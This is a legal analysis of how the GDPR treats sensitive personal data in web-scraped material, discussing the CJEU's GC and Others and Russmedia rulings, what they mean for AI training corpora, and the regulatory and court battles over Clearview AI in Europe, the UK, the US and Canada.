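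A man writes in an open forum, under his real name, about living with HIV. The diagnosis is his own and he wrote the post, so the outcome depends on what he knew and chose. If the forum warned him before he posted that anyone on the internet would be able to read the text, and he agreed, he has probably made his diagnosis manifestly public. If the forum presented itself as a support group and mentioned only in its terms of use that search engines could index it, he probably has not. A crawler would store the same text in either case. If he also mentions another member's diagnosis, the derogation does not cover that part, whatever the forum told him.

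A woman asks her followers to send cards to a named friend who is having chemotherapy. The friend did not publish this, so the derogation does not apply, however kind or widely shared the post is. It might apply if the friend had asked her to write the post, since she would arguably be carrying out the friend's own decision to publish, but the company would have to find that out and be able to show it.

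The parent's blog about the girl with epilepsy resembles the friend's post, and neither ruling settles whether a parent can publish on a child's behalf.

If hackers publish a hospital's files and a crawler copies a psychiatric report from them, the derogation does not apply, because the patient did nothing to publish the report. This is true however easy the report is to find, however long it has been online and however many newspapers have described it. If the patient then confirms the diagnosis in an interview, the derogation can cover what she said there. The medication, family history and therapist's notes in the leaked report remain protected, for the same reason that Meta could not use Schrems's browsing data. The derogation would not cover Lapine's surgical photographs either.

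### Proof and later deletion

The company has to prove that the derogation applies. The Court of Justice pointed out that under Article 5 the controller must be able to show that it processes data lawfully, and processing a diagnosis lawfully requires a valid derogation. The patient does not have to show that the forum's notice was unclear.

This is a heavy burden for a developer using a web-scraped corpus, who would need to know, for each protected fact, who wrote the page, whether the writer is the person described, and what choice the site offered at the time. Archived copies of a forum's notices might provide some of this for one forum, but hardly for millions of sites. A platform can meet the burden more easily because it holds its users' settings, which gives Meta an advantage when it trains AI on its own users' public posts.

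It is unsettled whether the exception in Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR still applies after the author deletes the post. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time without making earlier processing unlawful, but Article 9(2)(e) has no such rule. One reading is that the exception continues because a person who has published a fact cannot undo this. Another is that it lasts only as long as the person keeps the data public, because it rests on their own decision to accept the risk.

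A developer that copies a post from an archive after its author has deleted it would have to argue that the author still wants an unlimited audience, even though the deletion shows the opposite. If the developer copied the post before the deletion, each later use still needs its own justification. Rantos recalled that processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful once the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose. Deletion also changes what the author can reasonably expect, which counts in the balance under Article 6. But it would be hard to argue that a later deletion makes the original collection unlawful.

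### The objection that the ban covers almost everything

Together, the rulings leave little personal data clearly outside Article 9. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, a photograph can show a headscarf or a wheelchair, and a regular lunch order can suggest a religion. Software is also getting better at these inferences, so a shopping list that reveals nothing today may reveal a pregnancy to a later model. If all of this counts, almost every business with a customer list needs an Article 9 exception, and legitimate interest is not one. Authorities could not enforce a ban this broad evenly, so they would have to choose which companies to pursue, and companies could not predict the choice.

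The strict reading of the derogations makes the problem worse, and datenrecht.ch criticises it on principle. In its view, a court should interpret an exception by the same methods as any other provision, not narrowly just because it is an exception. A court that took this approach might accept a signed post on an open forum as manifestly public without examining the forum's settings.

The argument for reading Article 9 broadly is that Meta did not need Schrems to state his sexual orientation, because it could choose advertisements from his interests. If Article 9 covered only explicit statements, a company could infer the same fact from browsing records and use it under the looser rules for ordinary data, and the person would face the same discrimination. The ban still has limits. Recital 51 keeps ordinary photographs out of the biometric category, and the doping judgment shows that the court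 does not treat every possible inference as a protected fact.

This is a convincing answer for companies that build profiles of individuals. It is weaker for a text corpus, because the harm the court had in mind depends on somebody learning the fact about a particular person, and the developer may never look anybody up. That harm can still occur, since models can repeat what they were trained on. The obvious compromise would be a ban that depends on the company's purpose, but the court ruled that out when it held that purpose does not matter.

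An early draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of sensitive data by limiting most of the special categories to data that directly reveal the protected fact. This would have undone much of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. The final proposal of 19 November dropped this change. The Commission instead proposed changes to other concepts, including the definition of personal data and the rules on using personal data to train AI (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*).

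## Who must check for sensitive data: a search engine and a classified-ads site

An operator can act only on protected data it knows about, so it matters a lot who has to look for that data and when. The Court of Justice has ruled that a search engine may wait until the person concerned makes a request, while the operator of a classified-ads site must check before an advertisement appears. Both rulings come from the Grand Chamber, the large formation of judges that hears the court's most important cases.

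### Four requests to Google

In *Google Spain* (2014), the court held that a search engine is a controller in its own right. People can therefore ask it to remove a link from the results for their name, even if the publisher of the page acted lawfully. The page stays online, and other searches can still lead to it.

That case did not settle what happens when the page contains special categories of data. Four people in France raised the question after Google refused their requests. The Court of Justice of the EU describes their situations in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), usually called *GC and Others*.

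GC had run a mayor's office. In February 2011, while she was a candidate in a local election, somebody used a pseudonym to post a satirical photomontage of her and the mayor on YouTube. It referred explicitly to an intimate relationship between them. By the time Google refused her request, she had left the job and was neither a councillor nor a candidate.

In 2008, the newspaper *Libération* published an article about the suicide of a member of the Church of Scientology. It named AF as a public relations officer for the Church and reported what he had told the journalist. He too had since left his post.

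Investigators questioned BH and several other businessmen and politicians in an inquiry, opened in 1995, into the funding of a French political party. The case against him ended in 2010 with a discharge. Most of the articles dated from the start of the inquiry, so they did not mention the discharge.

ED had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexual assaults on children under 15. Two newspapers had reported the hearing, and one included intimate details about him.

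GC's and AF's links concerned sex life and religion, which Article 9 of the GDPR covers. The other two complainants' links concerned criminal proceedings, which Article 10 covers. Article 10 applies even to BH, because information about an investigation counts whether or not the person committed the offence. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, closed all four complaints, and the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

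### Why a search engine may wait

The court rejected Google's argument that the special nature of its work should exempt it from the ban. The ban covers every kind of processing and every controller, and no provision makes an exception for search engines. An exception would not make sense either, because a search engine can add to the harm. Anyone who searches for a name gets an organised overview of that person's life, including pages the searcher would not have found otherwise.

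But the court then limited the ban. A search engine is responsible for referencing a page, and above all for showing the link to people who search for the person's name, but not for the presence of the data on somebody else's page. The ban therefore applies to it only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which the court took to mean through a check that follows a request from the person concerned. Every party that addressed the point had said much the same, and none had argued for checks in advance.

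Requiring Google to check only after a request is practical, since it would otherwise have to examine each page before indexing it, but the legal reasoning has a gap. The link appears under the person's name from the day Google indexes the page, and the harm begins then, whether or not anybody complains. The European Law Blog's commentary on the ruling, *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019), expresses surprise that the court never identified the derogation Google had been using. The court's answer must be that Google needs none until it receives a request, but nothing in the wording of Article 9 makes the ban depend on a complaint.

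### How to weigh a request

When a person asks a search engine to remove a link to a page containing special categories of data, it must in principle do so unless a derogation applies. The search engine cannot rely on explicit consent, because the court thought it scarcely conceivable that a search engine would ask for it, and a person who requests removal no longer consents. The derogation for data that the person manifestly made public covers the search engine as well as the website, but the person can still object on grounds relating to their own situation.

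That leaves the derogation for substantial public interest, which the court tied to the public's freedom of information. The operator must ask whether showing the link after a search for the person's name is "strictly necessary" to protect this freedom. The person's rights normally prevail, but the result depends on how sensitive the information is and how much interest the public has in it, which varies with the person's role in public life. The court did not name a law that authorises search engines to rely on this derogation, although the derogation requires one. It pointed to the right to information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and to Article 17(3)(a) of the GDPR, which limits the right to erasure to protect that right.

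The court left the French judges to decide the four cases. Under its test, GC seems to have the strongest claim, because the montage concerned her sex life and she had left politics. AF's claim is less clear, because he had spoken to the journalist as the organisation's spokesman and Google could argue that he had made his affiliation public himself. For ED, the seriousness of the crimes favours keeping the links, though it is hard to see why the public needs the intimate details.

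For reports of old proceedings, the court added further factors, including the outcome, the time that has passed and the consequences of publication for the person. It also held that, even when the links stay, the search engine must, at the latest when it receives the request, arrange the results so that the first ones reflect the current legal position. Someone who searched for BH would then see the discharge before the investigation.

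The company decides first, and a person who disagrees can go to the data protection authority or a court. People have asked Google to remove nearly seven million pages since 2014, and Google considers 3.2 million of those requests legally invalid, according to Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*. Daphne Keller, now at Stanford Law School, was a lawyer for Google when the court decided *Google Spain*.

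### A false advertisement in Romania

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-ads site, that presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her phone number and photographs from her social media account. She complained, and Russmedia Digital, which owns the site, removed the advertisement within an hour. By then it had appeared on other websites, where it stayed online. She and Russmedia disagreed about whether the company had passed its advertisements on to those sites or the sites had scraped them.

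A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman €7,000. An appeal court found for Russmedia because it merely hosted other people's content, and a further appeal brought the case to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), summarises the ruling of 2 December 2025. Under the rule for search engines, removing the advertisement within an hour would surely have been quick enough. The court instead looked at what Russmedia should have done before the advertisement went online.

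The court first had to decide whether Russmedia was a controller, since a stranger had written the text. Against its advocate general's advice, it found that Russmedia and the stranger were joint controllers. Russmedia's terms of use allowed it to copy, modify and distribute the advertisements and transfer them to partners, so it could exploit the data for its own commercial purposes. It also organised the advertisements into categories, influenced who saw them and for how long, and let people post anonymously. Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the court seems to list these features as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough.

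The claim about the woman's sex life fell under Article 9 although it was false. FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the operative part of the ruling. Before publication, the operator must:

1. identify advertisements that contain special categories of data
2. verify whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear in them
3. if not, refuse to publish, unless the advertiser can show that this person has explicitly consented or that another derogation applies

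The GDPR's security rules also require the operator to take suitable measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully. The court reasoned that a victim may be unable to erase data from the internet once other sites have copied them, as they did here. An operator is not necessarily liable for every copy. Woods reads the duty as one to prevent scraping as far as possible, and notes that nobody yet knows which measures would be enough.

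### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Since 2000, EU law has shielded companies that store content for their users. Under Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive, a host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know about it and removes it quickly once it does. Article 15 adds that member states may not impose a general duty to monitor what users post. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's newer law on online platforms, now contains both rules. Russmedia removed the ad within an hour, so it seems a clear example of a host that Article 14 protects.

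Under Article 1(5)(b), the directive does not apply to questions covered by EU data protection law. Under Article 2(4), however, the GDPR is "without prejudice" to the directive's rules on hosts. Read alone, the first provision favours the woman and the second favours Russmedia. The court held that Article 2(4) preserves the exemption only for matters other than data protection. Russmedia could still invoke the exemption against a defamation claim, for example, but not against a claim that it had breached the GDPR.

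The outcome might differ under the DSA, which is "without prejudice" to the GDPR, just as the GDPR is to the DSA. In *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Keller (2026) treats this as one possible way to reach a different outcome, but is wary of it because the phrase is so open to interpretation.

### Does the ruling require general monitoring?

To find the advertisements that contain protected data, an operator has to examine all of them. Critics say this amounts to general monitoring. The court said the duties could not be classified that way but did not explain why. Erik Tuchtfeld's *A General Obligation to Monitor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) contrasts *Russmedia* with a 2022 case in which Poland challenged a copyright rule that in effect required upload filters. In that case, the court spent 41 paragraphs on whether the rule respected freedom of expression,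 and it approved the rule because the legislature had included safeguards for lawful posts. In *Russmedia*, it did not examine freedom of expression.

Tuchtfeld expects platforms to block lawful content when in doubt, because they risk liability from the moment of publication. If protected data are rare on a site, most of the advertisements its filter flags will be harmless, as when web-scraped corpora are filtered. The people who submitted them would have to identify themselves or wait for an employee to check the ad.

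Critics also fear for anonymous posting, because an operator cannot check that an advertiser is the person in the photograph without learning who the advertiser is. Keller points out that on a site with personal advertisements for paid sex, the checks could produce a private register of sex workers and might drive some of them off the internet into more dangerous conditions. Publi24 has such a section, which the court did not mention. Keller also asks whether a forum for people with HIV would have to demand identification from anyone who posts identifiable details.

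The ruling requires an identity check only for advertisements that contain data covered by Article 9, so it does not stop someone selling a sofa from posting anonymously. Anonymous abuse was also the problem in this case, since the woman could not sue a person nobody could identify. The objection about monitoring is harder to answer, because the operator still has to review every advertisement to find the ones that contain such data.

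The main reply to the critics is that the facts were unusual. Woods points out that the ruling builds on earlier cases about joint controllers and depends on the presence of special categories of data. The court said that the right measures depend on the context and the risks, so a recipe site could have to do less than a site that carries sex advertisements. The law firm Reed Smith thinks that a platform whose terms claim fewer rights over users' content might not be a controller.

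Keller doubts that these limits will hold. Terms like Russmedia's are common, as the European Commission told the court. The reasoning does not depend on anything specific to advertisements, and the operators of social networks know as well as Publi24's operator does that some users post intimate facts about others. Germany's highest civil court evidently saw a connection, because it had suspended a dispute over a false quotation on Facebook to wait for the ruling. If the duties extend to blogging services, the company hosting the blog about the girl with epilepsy would have to identify the diagnosis before publishing the post and ask the parent to show that a derogation applies, which few people who want to protect children from scraping have asked for.

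In the United Kingdom, only the older of the two rulings, *GC and Others*, keeps its status as a precedent. Judgments that the Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020 do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account. Woods also mentions a Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, which suggested that the hosting exemption could apply to data protection claims.

### The exemption shrinks further in 2026

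An operator that follows *Russmedia* takes on a new risk of losing the hosting exemption, which protects companies that play a neutral role. When it examines an advertisement for protected data, it may also learn that the advertisement is fraudulent or infringes a trademark. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a host does not lose its protection solely because it makes diligent efforts to obey the law, but Keller expects claimants to argue that the efforts were not diligent or that there were other reasons to deny protection.

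In 2021 the court accepted that YouTube could sort videos into categories and recommend them without losing the exemption. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes two stricter judgments from 2026. On 16 June, in *WebGroup Czech Republic* and *Coyote System*, the court held that a host that uses algorithms to determine what it broadcasts can gain control over users' information and so lose the exemption. On 16 July, in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, it held that Google could not rely on the exemption for YouTube channels whose content it examines before sharing revenue with them.

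A German court in Frankfurt went further on 17 September, holding that Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking gave it control over the content of fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Rijo (2026), *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*. The advertisements had used a company's logo and pictures of its founder to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that such rulings punish platforms for ranking content and neglect the fraudsters who produce it.

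None of these cases depended on the GDPR. But they make it less reassuring that *Russmedia* affects only data protection claims, because a platform that ranks and promotes posts may now lack the exemption for other claims too.

### Whether a scraper is more like Google or Publi24

The two Grand Chamber rulings are compatible if a controller's duty depends on what its own activity adds and what it can check. The page about GC would have been online without Google, whereas the false advertisement reached the public through Publi24. An ads site can also ask each advertiser for proof before publication, while Google has nobody to ask.

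This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A page does much less harm if nobody can find it by searching for a name, so Google can contribute a lot to the harm. And if capability were decisive, one would expect Google to bear a heavier duty than a Romanian ads site. Part of the difference may come from how the parties argued the cases. Google, several governments and the Commission made submissions in *GC and Others*, while Russmedia, as Keller notes, did not file a brief.

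Like Google, a company that scrapes the web to train an AI model copies other people's pages and has nobody to ask. A court in Cologne has relied on *GC and Others* in a case about Meta's AI training, and the EDPB derives four conditions from the same judgment in its draft guidelines on scraping. The part of those guidelines on special categories does not mention *Russmedia*.

The comparison with Google is weaker once a developer has the data. The court let Google wait for a request because the harm came from a link that appears when someone searches for a person's name. GC could search for her own name, see the link and complain. The people whose résumés were in CommonPool had no reason to look, so a duty that begins with a request would have helped them little. Google can also drop a link without rebuilding its index, but a developer cannot easily remove a diagnosis from a trained model.

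In this respect the developer is closer to Publi24, because it holds the pages for some time before it trains on them, as an ads site holds an advertisement before publishing it, and can use that time to check them. But it cannot verify who wrote a page. If a court applied the *Russmedia* duties strictly, the developer would have to drop every page on which its filter found protected data about an identifiable person, unless it could prove that a derogation applied.

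The publisher of a scraped dataset is closer still to the classified-ads site, because the dataset makes the data available to strangers. Anyone can download CommonPool's captions, including the one about the child in hospital, and pass them on. The publisher could argue that its links lead to other people's pages, as Google's do, but the captions are in the dataset itself.

*Russmedia* also affects scrapers, because it requires the site to try to keep them out. If a company gets around a site's block on copying, it will struggle to argue that people on the site expected it to take their data. Some sites will have trouble deciding whom to block, because EU law sometimes requires them to let others in. The European Commission fined X €40 million under the DSA for denying researchers access to its data and trying to stop them from scraping it, and rejected X's argument that sharing these public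 posts would violate the GDPR.

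## Clearview AI and faces taken from public photographs

Clearview AI, a New York company, scrapes the web to identify people, so unlike the developer of a language model, it cannot argue that it never looks anybody up. A client uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the software returns other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court ruling, lists a person's identity, relationships, politics and religion among the things a search can reveal. Clearview's clients once included private companies, such as the department store Macy's, but are now only government agencies and their contractors.

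### From a photograph to a template

A British tribunal heard evidence from Clearview's general counsel on how the system works. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces its findings, which come down to five steps:

1. Crawlers copy images from public web pages, together with the page's address and the text next to the image. From social media they also take the name and description on the profile.
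2. Software checks each image for a face. Since 2022 Clearview has discarded images without one.
3. A neural network turns each face into a template, stored as a vector of numbers.
4. Clearview stores the templates, the pictures and the accompanying text in separate databases. Templates of similar faces lie close together, which makes searching faster.
5. When a client uploads a picture, the software makes a template of that face too and returns the stored pictures with the most similar templates. Clearview also keeps the client's picture.

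Face recognition systems commonly measure the similarity of two templates a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The result is close to 1 for two good pictures of the same person and much lower for pictures of different people.

The crawlers that collect Clearview's images do not bypass passwords. Clearview's own general crawler skips sites whose robots.txt files block search engines, but the company also buys images from contractors whose crawlers ignore those files. In January 2022, Clearview estimated that 2% of its images included the location where they were taken. In a database of 20 billion images, that would be 400 million.

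Clearview holds biometric data from step 3 onwards. Step 2 does not produce biometric data because the software detects only that there is a face, not whose it is. The ban in Article 9 applies to the template as soon as it exists, even if no client ever searches for the person. It can also apply to the text copied at step 1 if the text reveals a person's religion or illness.

### Why a public photograph does not make the template public

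Clearview's simplest defence is that it uses only pictures anyone can see. A template adds no information to the picture, since anyone with suitable software could calculate the template from it. A police officer may look through public photographs for a suspect's face, and on this view Clearview just does the same thing faster.

Clearview could avoid the ban if it could rely on the derogation for data that the person has manifestly made public. In its 2023 guidelines on police use of facial recognition, the EDPB rejected the view that this derogation covers face templates made from published photographs. It would cover a template only if the person had deliberately made the template itself public, and publishing a photograph does not do that. The judgments against Meta support this. Many people in Clearview's database did not post their own pictures, and those who did were not choosing to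 publish a template, which did not exist yet.

A face template can be used to find out more about a person than the photograph shows, even though the template comes entirely from the photograph. A stranger who sees an unnamed woman in the background of a holiday photograph learns almost nothing about her, but a company that compares her face with billions of others may find her name and employer. Appearing in the photograph does not mean she has published her template, just as leaving fingerprints on a café glass does not mean publishing them.

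Even without Article 9, Clearview would need a legal basis. France's CNIL decided its case on this point. It found that people who put photographs online do not expect a company to use them in facial recognition software, and that the scale and intrusiveness of the processing outweighed Clearview's commercial interest.

### Fines in five countries

In 2021 Privacy International, a British charity, and other groups complained about Clearview in five countries. Regulators in all five found its conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. Italy, the United Kingdom, Greece and France fined the company, but Austria did not. The Dutch authority later imposed the largest fine.

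| Country | Decision | Sum | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis for biometric and location data, poor information, no limit on storage |
| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Breaches of nine GDPR articles, including Articles 6 and 9, and no impact assessment |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unlawful processing, no information to the people concerned, an unanswered request for access |
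| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis, failure to respect access and erasure rights, no cooperation |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | No proof that Clearview had obeyed the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data, poor information, ignored access requests |

The fines in euros total €95.7 million. The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data about people in their countries or to delete the data it held. The Dutch authority issued four such orders, which would in effect force Clearview to end its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Clearview faces up to €5.1 million more if it disobeys them. It cannot challenge the Dutch fine in court because it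 did not object to the decision in time, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

None of the authorities has announced that Clearview paid. France's second fine is the clearest evidence that the company disobeyed an order. The CNIL had given it two months to comply, with €100,000 due for each day after that, and later charged it for 52 days. Werner (2024) reported in an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, a blog post by an AI auditing firm, that the Dutch fine remained unpaid, but cited no document.

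Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU, that the GDPR does not apply to it, and that the Dutch decision is unenforceable, The Paypers reported. It may be right about enforcement, because American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, and European authorities have nothing to seize from a company with no assets in Europe.

Clearview's database has kept growing despite the European fines. Plaintiffs in the American litigation put it at more than three billion photographs, according to Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*. It held more than 20 billion images by the time of the British fine in May 2022, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition firm may resist order to delete data of UK residents*, and more than 60 billion by March 2025, according to the National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members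 receive equity Clearview AI*.

Regulators and activists have therefore turned their attention to the people who run the company. The Dutch authority announced in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, the organisation that Maximilian Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could matter more than another fine because managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

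### The British case is about jurisdiction

Clearview appealed against the British fine. So far the litigation has concerned only whether the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, had the power to act against a foreign company. No court or tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law.

From June 2019 to March 2020, Clearview let several British organisations try its service, and they ran 721 searches. Travers Smith, a law firm, names the Metropolitan Police and the Ministry of Defence among Clearview's former clients. After the trial, Clearview had no office or clients in the country, so the ICO could rely only on Article 3(2)(b), under which the GDPR covers foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory.

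On 17 October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal decided that Clearview's clients monitor people when they search for them and that Clearview's processing relates to this monitoring, which brought the company within the territorial reach of the law. But it set aside the fine and the order because Article 2(2)(a) excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First Tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the clients were foreign governments, whose activities fall outside that scope. The tribunal thought that Clearview shared the exclusion.

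Clearview's best legal argument in Europe is that if a Brazilian police force may run its own face database without the ICO's permission, the ICO should not be able to gain control over that database by regulating its supplier. Clearview called such control back-door regulation of foreign states.

The Upper Tribunal rejected the argument on 6 October 2025. It held that Article 2(2)(a) concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member states. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the tribunal reasoned that the exclusion does not concern foreign states or the private companies that serve them. The tribunal also read "monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be enough, even if no human is watching, when someone may later use the data to profile a person. Clearview could therefore be monitoring people itself, as well as helping its clients do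 so.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide on the breaches and the fine. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) stresses that the Upper Tribunal did not rule on either. On 19 December 2025, before the First-tier Tribunal had decided, Clearview obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal.

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports three grounds of appeal, taken from Privacy International's written argument: that Clearview does not monitor behaviour itself, that its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring, and that services to foreign states are exempt in any case. If Privacy International is right about how these fit together, Clearview must win on the first ground and at least one of the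 other two for its appeal to succeed.

On the exemption, Privacy International argues that only a state can claim a state's protection and that Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. Choosing to sell to a foreign police force does not make a private company part of a state. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also warns that an order to delete data could end its business. This is somewhat plausible, because a face does not show where a person lives, and Clearview would have to work out which of its billions of pictures show British residents.

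By early December 2026 the court had not published a judgment. If Clearview wins, the fine and the order will no longer apply. If it loses, the First-tier Tribunal will examine whether Clearview broke the law.

The outcome also matters to other foreign scrapers. The Upper Tribunal's definition of monitoring depends on whether individuals could be profiled later, which fits a face database much better than a text corpus for a language model. A foreign developer with no British users might therefore fall outside UK data protection law, but one that offers a chatbot in the UK is covered anyway, because the law also applies to foreign companies that offer services there.

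### Illinois and the First Amendment

In January 2020, *The New York Times* revealed what Clearview was doing, and lawsuits followed across the United States. The strongest relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get written consent before scanning someone's face. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in state court in Chicago, while other plaintiffs brought class actions that a federal court there took over.

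Clearview answered that BIPA violated the First Amendment because the company gathers public information, analyses it and tells its clients what it found, much as a search engine or a reporter does. The Supreme Court had said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. Clearview's supporters could argue that if a state can forbid someone to analyse a public photograph, it can also forbid them to analyse a public document. The ACLU replied that scanning a face is conduct, like taking a fingerprint, and that selling the result does not make it speech.

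In August 2021 Judge Pamela Meyerson, who heard the ACLU's case, accepted that the scanning had some constitutional protection because Clearview used it to produce information, but she did not apply the strictest test. She asked whether BIPA served an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary, and found that it did. Clearview could still copy public photographs and express any opinion about them, but it needed a person's consent to extract biometric data from their face. In February 2022 Sharon Johnson Coleman, the federal judge in the class actions, rejected the defence on similar grounds.

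Both judges decided only whether the lawsuits could go ahead. The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on the First Amendment defence, so the two decisions rejecting it do not bind other courts.

In its settlement with the ACLU, which the state court approved on 11 May 2022, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database, except where it complies with BIPA. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out and agreed not to serve state and local agencies in Illinois for five years. But it kept its database and its largest market, government agencies elsewhere.

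Clearview has since extended the opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in some, when new biometric privacy laws required it. It obeyed American states that could enforce their laws against it. Opting out is awkward, though, because people who want their faces removed must send Clearview a photograph so that it can find them.

### A settlement paid in company shares

A victory for the plaintiffs in the class actions could have bankrupted Clearview and left them with little. BIPA allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and according to the mediator, a retired federal judge, Clearview could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

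The lawyers instead negotiated a stake in the company. The class would receive the value of 23% of Clearview if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master, another retired judge, could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, provided he did so by 30 September 2027. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated the company's value at $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million. The settlement did not restrict Clearview's business any further.

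Illinois residents in the class would each get ten shares of this sum, residents of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If every American were in the database and made a claim, a share would be worth about seven cents before legal fees, so an Illinois resident would receive about 71 cents. Far fewer people would claim, which would raise the payments without changing the ratio between the groups.

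Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. Two members of the nationwide group, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed, and on 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval because nobody had negotiated for people outside the four favoured states. Every representative who endorsed the deal came from one of those states and would gain if residents there received more and everyone else less. The judges thought BIPA claims may well deserve more than the others, but without separate representatives and lawyers they could not tell whether a ten-to-one split of shares was fair.

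Hamilton also noted, as a possible "red flag", that all eight original representatives had refused the settlement and that the lead lawyers had replaced them with four new ones.

The judges rejected the objectors' argument that the settlement made victims into shareholders, who would be paid more the further Clearview expanded the invasion of privacy they had sued over. They replied that any stake in a company is uncertain and that the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violates. They also did not think a ban on the business was necessary. They considered the nationwide group's claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself speculative, partly because the company had taken only photographs that were already public.

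The case is back before the district court, and the parties may negotiate a similar deal with better representation. For most Americans, the fact that a photograph was public still weakens their claim, but Illinois residents have a statute that covers the face scan wherever the picture came from.

### What "publicly available" means in Canada

Canadian privacy laws require consent for most uses of personal information but make an exception for publicly available information, as defined by regulation. The federal regulation covers, among other things, information in a publication, "including a magazine, book or newspaper", if the person it is about provided it.

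Clearview argued that the exception in Canadian privacy law for publicly available information covered open web pages. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta disagreed. They read the exception narrowly because it removes the need for consent, and they found that social media did not resemble the sources it lists. They also found Clearview's purpose inappropriate because the company had in effect put millions of people who had done nothing wrong into a permanent police line-up. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020 but refused to delete its data. In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners ordered it to stop collecting data and delete what it had.

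The courts then disagreed about the exception. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order and the commissioner's narrow reading. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby of Alberta's Court of King's Bench agreed that the law applied to Clearview and that the Alberta commissioner had read the regulation reasonably. But he held that the regulation violated freedom of expression. He reasoned that if open web pages are not publicly available, ordinary search engines also need the consent of everyone they index, and that the government had not justified so broad a restriction. He struck out the words about magazines, books and newspapers so that "publication" would have its ordinary meaning.

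This was Clearview's greatest success on free expression, but its business still failed a separate requirement. Alberta's law demands a reasonable purpose whether or not the information is public, and Feasby accepted the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. His approach distinguishes a search engine from a face database by what each does with the pages, which seems more workable than arguing over whether Facebook resembles a magazine. Clearview kept litigating in Canada, and in late 2025 Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* mentioned an appeal there as well as the British one.

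### The argument from solved crimes

Clearview told Computer Weekly that its technology had helped the police find hundreds of criminals at large, including paedophiles and terrorists, and identify victims of child abuse. The company gives no way to check that number, but the technology does have real uses. Linklaters' *Empty threats* reports that Clearview offered its service to Ukraine to identify combatants and the dead on both sides. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs wants accounts for missing-person investigations. Defence lawyers have used it too. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn faced a charge over a fatal car crash until his lawyer used Clearview to find the passer-by who had pulled him out of the passenger seat.

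Nobody could have found that witness in a database of convicted criminals, which is the best reason to include everyone. The main objection is that the same system can also find any protester, patient or former partner, and a rule that limits searches to serious crimes depends on the agencies running the searches to follow it. One current user is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US immigration police, which spends heavily on Clearview, according to Cushing and Masnick's *Clearview stories*.

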